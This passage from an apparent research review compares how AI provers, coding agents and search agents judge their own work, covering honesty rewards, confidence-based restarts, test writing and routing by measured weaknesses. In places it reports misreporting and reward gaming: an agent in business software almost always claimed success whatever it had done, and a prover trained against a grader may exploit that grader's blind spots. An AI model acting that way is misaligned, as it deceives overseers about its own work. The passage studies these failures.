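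For the hardest problems, the team used far more computing power. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks in the first round. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its checks, preferably ones that reported a flaw, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. This process repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

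Mathematicians graded the results. The model reached gold-medal level at both the 2025 IMO, where it solved five of the six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six and got partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it had not fully solved a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

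### Gold without the honesty reward

Shao and colleagues do not report results for a prover trained without the honesty term, so we can't tell from their scores how much that term contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), a team at the chip company NVIDIA, used largely the same reward design but dropped the honesty term, giving all the weight to the proof and none to the self-assessment. Their system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold threshold.

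A prover can therefore reach gold without the honesty reward, but the NVIDIA system still depended heavily on checking. Two versions of its model each graded every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were perfect. One version was trained on more than 200,000 grading examples.

Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, using three other companies' models to decide which were correct. The panel accepted 1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones. If 12 perfect grades out of 16 had been enough, it would have rejected only 31% of the correct proofs but accepted 25% of the incorrect ones. The researchers chose the strict rule because accepting an incorrect proof could end the search, while a rejected correct proof remained a candidate for submission.

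Strictness did not help when all the graders missed the same mistake. One proof in the test relied on an invalid symmetry argument, yet three versions of the model gave it full marks in all 24 of their gradings. At the IMO, both the system's graders and the outside jury overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each. Repeated grading corrects random errors, but not mistakes that every grader misses. A prover trained against a grader may also learn to exploit the mistakes that grader misses. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade another model's training, warns that this kind of reward is vulnerable to the judge's quirks.

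### Does practice at judging improve solving?

Experiments with smaller models come closer to isolating the effect of rewarding accurate self-assessment. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and then state whether their answer was correct. A right answer with a right verdict earned a reward of 1, a right answer with a wrong verdict 0.5, and a wrong answer that the model judged wrong 0.25. The table gives averages over five tests. For a fairer comparison, it uses the version of their method without a separate change to the training algorithm.

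| Model size | Right answers, correctness reward only | Right answers, verdict reward added | Right verdicts, correctness reward only | Right verdicts, verdict reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 78.1% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.3% | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.6% | 71.1% |

The verdicts improved greatly, but the answers improved by only about a point. That smaller gain is uncertain because Pan and colleagues took the correctness-only figures from an earlier paper.

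The verdict scores also overstate how well the models check their answers. With the full method, the smallest model solved 4.6% of the AIME 2024 problems and gave the right verdict on 91.7% of its answers. It would have been right 95.4% of the time if it had called every answer wrong. Early in training, the models called nearly every answer correct, which earned more reward as their answers improved. They learned to spot errors only after this improvement slowed.

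Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found a larger benefit from practice at judging. For each of three Qwen2.5 models, they trained one copy only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The judging copies solved about as many problems as the solving copies. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 38.4% and 38.9%, but the judging copy wrote a quarter as much text.

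The researchers also conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. Their results support this for the smaller models but less clearly for the largest. The largest model judged another model's solutions with 64.5% accuracy before training, 68.8% after training to solve and 69.5% after training to judge.

### A coding agent that learns to test its patches

The most relevant comparison for agents is in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which first tested self-review without training, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified. The agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. It could run tests, unlike the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, but 78% to 85% of the audits changed no code. Consistent with the 2023 finding, the agent solved 36.8% of the issues with audits and 37.8% in a single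 attempt without them. Auditing also took more than four times as many steps.

One reason is that an agent that misunderstands a request will write a test with the same misunderstanding. Another is that, before reinforcement learning, the median test contained no assertions (statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong), so it could reject only patches that crashed.

Part of the remedy needs no training. Mohsin and colleagues ran each test twice, once with the patch and once without it. If a test for the online shop's double charges passes on the old code, it doesn't detect the fault, so a pass on the new code is no evidence that the patch works. A search built around this comparison solved 52.8% of the issues, while eight independent attempts solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. Without the comparison, the search solved 47.4%.

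The team then trained the agent to write better tests. During training, the harness produced faulty variants of each patch and collected other failed attempts at the same issue. The reward rose with each wrong patch a test caught. It fell by 0.5 if the test approved one of the agent's own wrong patches, and by 0.25 if it rejected a correct one. Whether the patch was correct still counted most, so a wrong patch could never score higher than a correct one. The table compares agents on 270 issues they had not trained on. All of them started from the same model and had the same amount of reinforcement learning. Precision is the share of patches approved by the agent's tests that were correct.

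| Reinforcement learning | Issues solved at first attempt | Precision of tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Reward for catching wrong patches added | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Extra credit for the assertions that caught them | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Learning to check its work raised the agent's success rate by 3.4 points, or about nine issues. The gain is small, but DeepSeekMath-V2 has no comparison of this kind.

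In a second experiment, Mohsin and colleagues kept the untrained model's patches but used the trained model's tests to choose among them. This raised the success rate from 31.9% to 36.5%. Using the trained model's patches with the untrained model's tests gave 38.5%, and using the trained model for both gave 43.0%. Better checking therefore added about 4.5 percentage points whichever model wrote the patches.

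On the same set of patches, the untrained checker rejected 70% of the wrong ones and 32% of the right ones. The trained checker rejected 87% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. If 40% of first attempts are right and revision has the same odds as in the opening example, then by the earlier formula, revising every rejected patch would add 7.5 percentage points with the untrained checker and 12.5 with the trained one.

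The trained checker rejected 91% of faulty variants of the kinds used in its training, but only 74% of real mistakes by other systems.

### Why the proofs went better than the patches

The obvious difference between the prover and the three coding models is that only the prover was trained to assess its own work. Mohsin and colleagues' results show that such training helps with software too, so the difference between mathematics and software can't alone explain the gap. More reasoning is not a substitute for this training. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks, and changing how much they reasoned had almost no effect on the error.

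Proofs are also easier than patches to judge by reading. Everything that makes a proof valid should be on the page, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap. Whether a patch works depends on the rest of the program and on what the user wanted. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that ran a company's business software by writing code. The agent got clear error messages when its code was faulty but almost no feedback when it made bad decisions. In one case it assumed, without any evidence in the system, that damaged LED boards had to go into a fridge. The code ran, and the agent almost always reported success whatever it had done. An agent that repairs the online shop could pass every test it writes and still refund customers who should have waited for approval.

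Finally, the prover could act on its assessment. A low score led to another attempt, while the coding models' estimates had no effect on their patches. The gains in the other experiments fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues' models never used their verdicts, and the answers improved by about a point. Mohsin and colleagues used better tests to choose between existing patches, and success rose by more than four points.

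## Restarting a web search when final confidence is low

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) has an agent search the web again when its confidence in its final answer is low. The agent can simply start over because reading web pages changes nothing, whereas an agent that doubts a finished patch has to find the fault and may break working code when revising it. The team, at Alibaba, tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and on a similar set in Chinese.

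### How the restarts work

1. The agent searches the web and reads pages until it has an answer, then states its confidence from 0 to 100.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the harness accepts the answer.
3. If not, the agent starts again from the original question.
4. If ten attempts all fall short, the harness accepts the answer with the highest confidence.

Ou and colleagues tried three versions of the third step. In the first, the agent starts over without any information from its earlier attempts. In the second, it gets a summary of what it found before. In the last, it gets a list of its earlier answers, labelled as incorrect, and must not repeat them unless they turn out to be right.

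The threshold was the lowest confidence above which answers to 500 separate practice questions were more accurate than average by a chosen margin. A stricter threshold gave higher accuracy but needed more attempts. Raising the margin from 5% to 10% helped much more than raising it from 10% to 20%.

One BrowseComp question asks for a short film about a bullied high-school pupil and describes its director through clues about relatives and other films. The agent's first attempt took 71 steps and ended with *Dead Kids*, a full-length film by a different director, at 82% confidence. This was below the threshold, so the agent started over. The second attempt found the right film, *Lipstick*, in 18 steps, at 96% confidence.

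### Better judgement or just more attempts?

Each table cell lists accuracy, then the average number of attempts. A majority vote takes the most common of ten answers, and a weighted vote counts each answer in proportion to its stated confidence.

| Method | gpt-oss, BrowseComp | gpt-oss, Chinese set | DeepSeek, BrowseComp | DeepSeek, Chinese set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8%, 1 | 38.0%, 1 | 29.5%, 1 | 51.1%, 1 |
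| Majority vote | 47.5%, 10 | 50.5%, 10 | 36.7%, 10 | 59.9%, 10 |
| Weighted vote | 52.2%, 10 | 53.3%, 10 | 38.7%, 10 | 59.9%, 10 |
| Restart afresh | 52.1%, 3.8 | 51.6%, 2.3 | 41.3%, 5.7 | 59.2%, 3.4 |
| Restart with summary | 48.7%, 3.3 | 49.2%, 2.1 | 40.1%, 5.6 | 53.4%, 3.7 |
| Restart, earlier answers ruled out | 54.5%, 3.9 | 54.0%, 2.4 | 41.8%, 5.7 | 54.3%, 3.7 |

Restarting from scratch beat the majority vote in three of the four cases and came within a point of it in the fourth, using between a quarter and a little over half as many attempts as the vote. This is a stronger result than winning with the same number of attempts would be.

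Ou and colleagues did not test unguided retries, but an agent that restarted at random moments and submitted its last answer would be no more likely to be right than if it had submitted its first. Accuracy would stay at 33.8% for gpt-oss on BrowseComp, so the rise to 52.1% must come from the rule that decides which attempt to keep.

The rise also shows that the agent's confidence tends to be higher on better attempts at the same question. If confidence reflected only the question's difficulty, every attempt would get about the same confidence, and the harness would in effect pick one at random.

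However, part of the gain may not require self-knowledge. When an attempt filled the model's context (the text it can process at once) without producing an answer, the harness gave it a confidence of −1 and started again. Any harness can detect a missing answer. In *Glasseek* (2026), a search agent with 9 billion parameters made up to five attempts, restarting only when it had used all 500 turns without answering. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 54.5% to 61.6% without the agent ever judging its own work.

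The two kinds of vote give the cleanest measure of what self-knowledge adds to agreement alone, because both use ten attempts and differ only in whether confidence counts. Weighting votes by confidence added 4.7 and 2.8 percentage points for gpt-oss, and 2.0 and zero for DeepSeek.

How confidence is measured also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So et al., 2026) weighted search agents' votes by the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. Across 20 combinations of model and test, with eight attempts each, this beat a plain majority vote by less than a point on average. The researchers attribute the small gain to copying, because the model gives a high probability to any word it copies from a web page in its context, whether or not the page answers the question. Weighting each vote by how much of the final answer's wording appeared in a retrieved document beat the majority vote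 by about three points on average, but this measure comes from the search record rather than the model's judgement of itself.

Telling the agent that its earlier answers were wrong raised gpt-oss's accuracy by 2.4 points on both sets. It hardly changed DeepSeek's accuracy on BrowseComp and lowered it by 4.9 points on the Chinese set. DeepSeek got half of the Chinese questions right at the first attempt, so more of the answers the harness rejected may have been correct. A summary of a failed search can make the agent surer of the same wrong answer, and restarts with summaries were less accurate than fresh starts in all four cases. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar result for small coding models, which did better by sampling new solutions blindly than by repairing old ones.

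In ten attempts per question, gpt-oss found at least one right answer for 70.3% of the BrowseComp questions. The best restart method reached 54.5%, so telling right answers from wrong ones more reliably could add as many as 16 points without any improvement in searching.

### Confidence halfway through and at the end

A full attempt takes a lot of compute, so it would be better to recognise a failing search early. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether a model's stated confidence can be used to do this. They ran five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Each model attempted all 646 questions eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

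At the end of a run, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and test. Halfway through, verbal confidence and four measures based on word probabilities all averaged 0.60 or less. After 90% of a run, all five were still below 0.70. Training a classifier on all five signals did not help.

For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared final confidence with ten measures of how far the eight attempts at a question agreed. On both web-search tests, the confidence stated in a single attempt had a higher AUROC than any of these measures, though on Humanity's Last Exam the best of the ten did better. Confidence from one attempt can therefore often predict whether an answer is correct at least as well as agreement across eight.

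The largest model, Kimi K2.6, made the best halfway predictions, with an AUROC of 0.67. The other four models scored between 0.56 and 0.59, in no clear order by size or success rate.

### Changing direction during a search

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops its current line of search and tries another. Confidence can mislead before a switch, as it did in one agent's search for a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

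| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Repeat the search in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose pupils won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to combining the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read about Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

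The agent's confidence was lowest one step before it found the right man, so a harness that stopped the run at that low point would have stopped it too early. The early confidence figures were for lines of search that the agent soon gave up.

To count switches, the researchers looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese set and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches. When checked against 200 hand-labelled runs, this method missed about a quarter of the switches and almost never reported a false one.

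In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and the correctness of the final answer stayed below 0.15 in every combination of model and test. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and unreliable confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for GLM-4.7 within groups of similarly difficult questions. AUROC still rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

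This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has read more and may already have seen the answer. Nobody can tell during a run which switch will be the last, so a harness can't use the rise as a signal. Runs on Humanity's Last Exam contained far fewer switches than BrowseComp runs, but halfway confidence was of limited use there too.

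The wording of the prompt may also matter. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model, both asking for the chance that its current path would lead to the right answer, and halfway confidence remained weak. But an agent about to leave a path can correctly give that path a low chance and still have a good chance of answering the question. None of the three prompts asked for the agent's overall chance of reaching the right answer, whether by its current path or another.

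The outcome of a search is partly predictable at the halfway point. A second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

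### Why an overconfident agent can use a threshold

At the end of a run, the confidence of the models that Li and colleagues tested separated successful runs from failed ones well, but it was badly calibrated. Final confidence averaged 65%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, and ECE was 0.34. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and ECE was 0.46.

A restart rule can work even if the confidence percentages are inaccurate, as long as more confident answers are right more often, because the harness can set its threshold from past results, as in the ten-task example. In Ou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's answers with 90% to 94% confidence were right 53% of the time, and both models got almost no answers right when their confidence was below 70%.

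The next table gives the results of flagging every run with final confidence below a threshold as a failure. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, and recall is the share of failed runs that were flagged. In this comparison, 62% of runs failed. The last column is a rough calculation from these averages.

| Time of check | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
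|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 62% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 96% | 88% |
| End | 80% | 95% | 46% | 4% |
| End | 90% | 88% | 76% | 17% |

Applied halfway through a run, the 90% threshold flags nearly every failure, but only because it flags nearly every run. Applied at the end, it flags three-quarters of the failures and about one in six successful runs.

The earlier formula for revising an answer can be used to estimate how much this difference affects accuracy. Suppose a second attempt is right one time in five after a wrong first attempt, and wrong one time in three after a right one. Restarting runs at random would then leave accuracy almost unchanged. Restarting once whenever final confidence is below 90% would raise accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Using the halfway confidence instead would raise it by less than one point, while restarting 93% of the runs.

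A 90% threshold catches more failures, so it is the better choice when another attempt takes little compute. When an attempt takes a lot, 80% may be better, since almost every run restarted at that threshold has failed.

### Pausing to reflect during a run

Another approach uses confidence during the run to improve the next action. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes AUQ, a method built at Salesforce. The agent states its confidence in every proposed action and the reason for it, and both stay in its context. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent holds off on the action and reconsiders it three times in parallel, with an instruction to address the doubts it just described.

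The harness then scores each new action by adding the confidences of the attempts that proposed it and dividing by three. If two attempts propose opening a fridge, with 90% and 70% confidence, and one proposes opening a drawer, with 95%, the fridge scores 0.53 and the drawer 0.32, so the agent opens the fridge. If the best score is still too low and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, it gets its full history and reconsiders again.

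Zhang and colleagues tested AUQ on 140 simulated household tasks and 140 online shopping tasks.

| Method | Chores completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote on every action | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| AUQ | 74.3% | 42.9% |

AUQ did better than reflecting at every step, which suggests that an agent gains from knowing when to reflect. But AUQ also specifies what the agent should reconsider and chooses among several new actions, which may also explain the gain. Testing an agent that reflects in the same way and equally often, but at random steps, would show what the confidence contributed. AUQ beat voting by only seven or eight tasks in each test.

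Reflection can also make the confidence signal that triggers it less reliable. Confidence often rose more after reflection in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, so an agent with a bad plan could become more convinced of it, which Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation". Their data also support relying on late judgements. On the chores, the ordinary agent's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for its average confidence over the run.

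Li and colleagues compared AUQ with restarts in which the agent learned that its earlier answer was probably wrong. They used two models on their three tests and counted every step, including reflection and repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate than AUQ in all six cases, and its accuracy kept rising as they allowed more attempts.

The result is consistent with the weakness of confidence measured halfway through a task, but the settings may have favoured restarts. Li and colleagues ran AUQ with a threshold of 80%, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 95% for their own research tasks. A higher threshold would have triggered more reflection and used more computation. The comparison also didn't include a majority vote or random restarts, so it shows which use of confidence works better in a web search but doesn't measure how much confidence improves either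 method.

### When actions leave lasting changes

A search agent can abandon one line of search and start afresh on another, but a coding agent may have changed files or installed software that its later steps have to work with. Li and colleagues therefore expected confidence to be more informative during coding, and tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table gives the AUROC of verbal confidence, with the figures for questions averaged over the three earlier tests.

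| Model | Halfway, questions | Halfway, command line | End, questions | End, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Agents' confidence halfway through a run was clearly more informative in command-line tasks than on BrowseComp. Agents also changed direction less in command-line tasks, switching in 50% of runs and 2.1 times on average, compared with 87% and 8.5 times on BrowseComp. This is consistent with earlier actions committing an agent to a path.

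Other differences could produce the same result. Commands often return error messages, which are clearer evidence than a page of search results. The agents may also have recognised hard tasks from the outset. Qwen3.5-122B's AUROC was already 0.76 after a fifth of the run and reached only 0.78 by halfway, so the steps in between barely improved its predictions of success. Runs on Humanity's Last Exam contained fewer switches than those on the command line, yet halfway confidence predicted success less well there, so the number of switches can't be the whole explanation. Lasting changes don't guarantee reliable estimates either, since in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment the mid-task estimates for software repairs on SWE-bench Pro were barely better than guessing.

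If an agent's confidence during coding is informative, acting on it early could improve results. In the 2026 workshop paper *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues tested this on software repairs from SWE-Rebench with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their method estimates uncertainty at each step, weights some kinds of action more than others, and carries the estimate forward through the run. When confidence is low, the agent samples a new action. Success at the first submission rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, but runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

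This is the best result for intervening during a run, and it comes from stronger models than those in the web-search experiments. But the 15.6-point gain is the largest among the three models, and part of it may come from extra sampling. As with AUQ, resampling the same number of steps at random would show how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate rather than the extra attempts.

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) report contrary results for smaller coding models. They had three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters write short programs and rewrite them, up to five times, when a probe of their hidden states indicated high uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. Rewriting until the code passed its tests raised accuracy in all six, by 6 to 26 points.

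The evidence that rewriting did harm is weak. One of the two benchmarks had only 31 problems, so a 3-point drop there is a single problem. On the other, which had 155, two models solved five and six fewer problems and the third solved nine more. Using tests to discard programs also had an unfair advantage, because the same tests decided the score, so this method could never discard a program that counted as correct.

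Rakasi and colleagues argue that even an informative signal helps only if the action it triggers is reliable. In their experiment, the model wrote the first program by choosing its most likely word at each point, but it sampled words at random for the rewrites, which were probably worse on average. The probe's signal was also only weakly related to correctness. In BrowseConf, by contrast, a fresh attempt was as likely to succeed as the first, and final confidence was a good guide to which attempt to keep.

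Starting again is also harder when an agent has changed something. If an agent repairing the online shop doubts its finished patch, the harness can restore the old code and let it try again, but a restart can't recover refunds the agent has already sent to the wrong customers. A check at the end comes too late to prevent that, even if final confidence is far more accurate. The agent should check its confidence just before it sends the refunds, and judge whether that action is right rather than whether the whole job will succeed.

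## Letting an outside rule act on the model's known weaknesses

If an agent can't be relied on to stop before it refunds the wrong customers, its harness can decide when it should stop. The harness can record how often the model succeeds at each kind of work, and pass work to a person or another program where that record is poor. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compared this approach with showing the model its record and letting it decide.

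### Four ways of using one record

Wang first used a bank of 5,000 questions to measure the accuracy of 16 models in eight subjects, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. A subject counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it fell below the model's own median. The final experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. A confident failure is a wrong answer that a model gives without help in one of its weak subjects. The table shows confident failures as a share of all parts in weak subjects.

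| Use of the record | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| Model doesn't see it | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside router enforces the scores | 14.3% |

Seeing the scores made no significant difference. Adding the instruction did, so Wang's summary that only an outside constraint works goes too far.

Wang's headline 76% reduction is the fall from 60.0% to 14.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 62%, which matches a fall from about 562 silent failures per 1,000 tasks without the router to 214 with it. Wang doesn't explain where those two figures come from. They may be left over from a smaller analysis, because the title inside one chart mentions ten models and only the two set-ups with tools.

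The router clearly lowered the rate of confident failures, but by how much is less certain. The 76% reduction isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because its baseline includes a set-up without tools, where models failed more often and Wang never ran the router. Within each of the two set-ups that had a router, confident failures fell by about 60%. Other definitions of a weak subject give reductions of 53% to 61%. Failed connections left 28% of the results missing, and counting those as wrong gives a reduction of about 56%.

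### Total success and the cost of help

Some drop in confident failures was almost guaranteed, because a part handed to a helper can't count as one. A router that handed off every part in a weak subject would score zero even if the helper got them all wrong. The number of parts that end up right matters more, and Wang reports it for 11 of the models.

| Use of the record | Parts the model kept | Accuracy on those parts | Total success with perfect help |
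|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't see it | 89.8% | 36% | 42.6% |
| Model sees its scores | 84.7% | 37% | 46.3% |
| Scores and instruction | 76.5% | 38% | 52.3% |
| Outside router | 45.7% | 46% | 75.3% |

The router left the model with parts it was better at, so the record does identify the work the model is weak at. But the large rise in total success depends on help that is always right. In a separate set of 540 parts sent to people or tools, the help was right only 50.2% of the time.

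Wang therefore recalculated total success for less reliable helpers. In this version, the model answers every part when it works alone, and the router sends half of the parts to the helper. The columns for random choice and for sending everything to the helper follow from Wang's figures, assuming the helper is equally good at all parts.

| Helper's accuracy | Model alone | Random half passed on | Router | Everything passed on |
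|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 80% | 37% | 59% | 62% | 80% |
| 100% | 37% | 69% | 72% | 100% |

Using the record to choose which parts to pass to the helper adds just under four percentage points over choosing them at random, however good the helper is. The rest of the improvement comes from the helper being better than the model. If help were free, passing everything to the helper would be best.

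Wang also reports that models would have failed 61.3% of the parts the router took away, or 1.6 failures prevented for each unnecessary referral. But the model alone fails about 63% of all parts, so by this measure the router chose no better than chance. The success figures above imply about 70% instead, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

The cost of help is also unclear. In Wang's cost model, the router raises expected cost by 0.28% and expected time by 1.75%, to about ten seconds, which leaves little time for a person to read a question, let alone answer it.

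### The case against self-knowledge

Wang concludes that outside structure, rather than better self-knowledge, is the way to make agents safer. Hu and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that developers should make calibration a primary target of training and testing. MIRROR's results can't settle the disagreement because the study didn't include training to improve a model's self-knowledge. Wang accepts that such training might succeed where showing a model the scores failed.

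The "MIRROR gap" is meant to measure a model's overconfidence. It is the average absolute difference between the model's accuracy when it must bet on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. The size of the bets doesn't enter the formula, so the gap measures how much the format of a question changes the answers. Wang argues that the gap doesn't predict a model's confident failures once accuracy is taken into account, but that isn't evidence about self-knowledge.

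The more relevant comparison is with routing by the model's own confidence. When each method handed off 48% of parts, routing by subject record reduced confident failures to zero, while three confidence-based methods left between 30% and 32%. The measure favours the subject record because it ignores any failures the other methods prevented in strong subjects. Even so, handing off the same share at random would have left about 33%, so these models' confidence helped very little in their weak subjects.

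This benchmark has a single author, and language models wrote its questions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and many are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading proprietary model among them.

### Predicting success when a task combines two subjects

Wang's other main finding is that the models greatly overestimated their chances on tasks that need two skills at once, although they could partly predict which single subjects they were good at. On 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right.

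A model that is right 70% of the time in each of two subjects should succeed at about 49% of tasks that need both (0.7 × 0.7), provided its errors in the two subjects are independent. If the model estimates a 73% chance of success on such a task, the estimate may reflect only one of the subjects.

The paper's own measure, compositional calibration error, is the error of a model's prediction for the pair minus the error of its prediction for one subject. A model that predicts 80% for the pair and achieves 30%, and predicts 60% for the single subject and achieves 50%, scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The models scored between 0.43 and 0.76. An earlier version with only about 25 tasks gave 0.50 to 0.94.

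These scores may exaggerate the problem. If the result for each pair is a single right or wrong answer, a model that correctly gives itself a 50% chance will be off by 50 points every time. Comparing confidence directly with accuracy avoids this and still shows overconfidence of at least 19 points.

An outside record is also harder to use when a task combines subjects. Language with social reasoning gave one of the largest errors (0.73), and procedures with social reasoning gave the smallest (0.22), so the error for a pair can't be predicted from just one of its subjects. Eight subjects make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and each would need its own measurements. The router in the final experiment didn't have this problem because every task was already divided into two parts with the subjects labelled. A fault in the online shop's payments may also involve the database and the tax rules,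 and those subjects won't be labelled in advance.

### Keeping the knowledge outside the model

Wang's router still relies on knowledge of the model's abilities, but it acts on measured results instead of the model's self-assessment. The model and router together account for their limits better than the model does alone, much as thresholds that researchers set from past results made better use of GPT-4.1's estimates.

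There is good evidence that a model's past results can be a better guide to its behaviour than its own predictions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 versions of language models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a right answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation and 0.19 when it also had its own past results. When a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, made the predictions with the same past results, the correlation was 0.28.

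Most of these tests measured conduct rather than ability. On the test of ability, a model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of other models, because models mostly do worst on the same subjects. A harness could therefore start with other models' records until it has one for its own model.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. After both models were trained on the same kind of data, Qwen2.5-72B predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were right more accurately than Llama did. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own decisions helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. Models may therefore have some private information about themselves, though that experiment concerned their decisions rather than their chance of being right.

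A record of past results is enough when the same kinds of task recur and the model's success rate on them is clearly above or below the threshold for acting. If the agent has failed at most of its past repairs to the refund code, the harness can send the next one to an engineer without consulting the agent. The success rates have to be measured again when the model changes, which takes about 8,000 calls and three hours with MIRROR.

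### Differences within a subject

A success rate for a whole subject can't separate its easy tasks from its hard ones. Research on routing, which sends each question to one of several models, shows how much this limits the gains. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers on 21 sets of questions. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% over the best single model, or matched that model at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several did no better than always using it.

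When choosing among small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that picks the best model for each question set. They rarely identified the questions where a different model would have done better. On questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the leading routers chose one of those models only about 24% of the time.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, found a similar limit with eight small models. Choosing a correct model whenever at least one of them was right would have added 10 to 31 percentage points to the best single model's accuracy. The best router that saw only the question achieved 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. Language models acting as routers can solve more tasks by asking for help more often, but *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) attributes their gains mainly to unnecessary help.

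Sometimes the model's own response is a better guide for routing a question than its subject. Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, tested routers on 144 new biology questions. A router based on the type of question always chose the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and so got the same 85 right as Haiku alone. Calling GPT-5.6 Luna whenever Haiku gave no answer raised the score to 92, but it also increased the cost by 11%, which exceeded the experiment's budget. Luna alone got 86 right and cost 30% more than Haiku.

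This rule was an easy case because a missing answer scores zero, so a second attempt can't lower the score. At least three of Haiku's 16 non-answers were refusals to help rather than admissions of ignorance.

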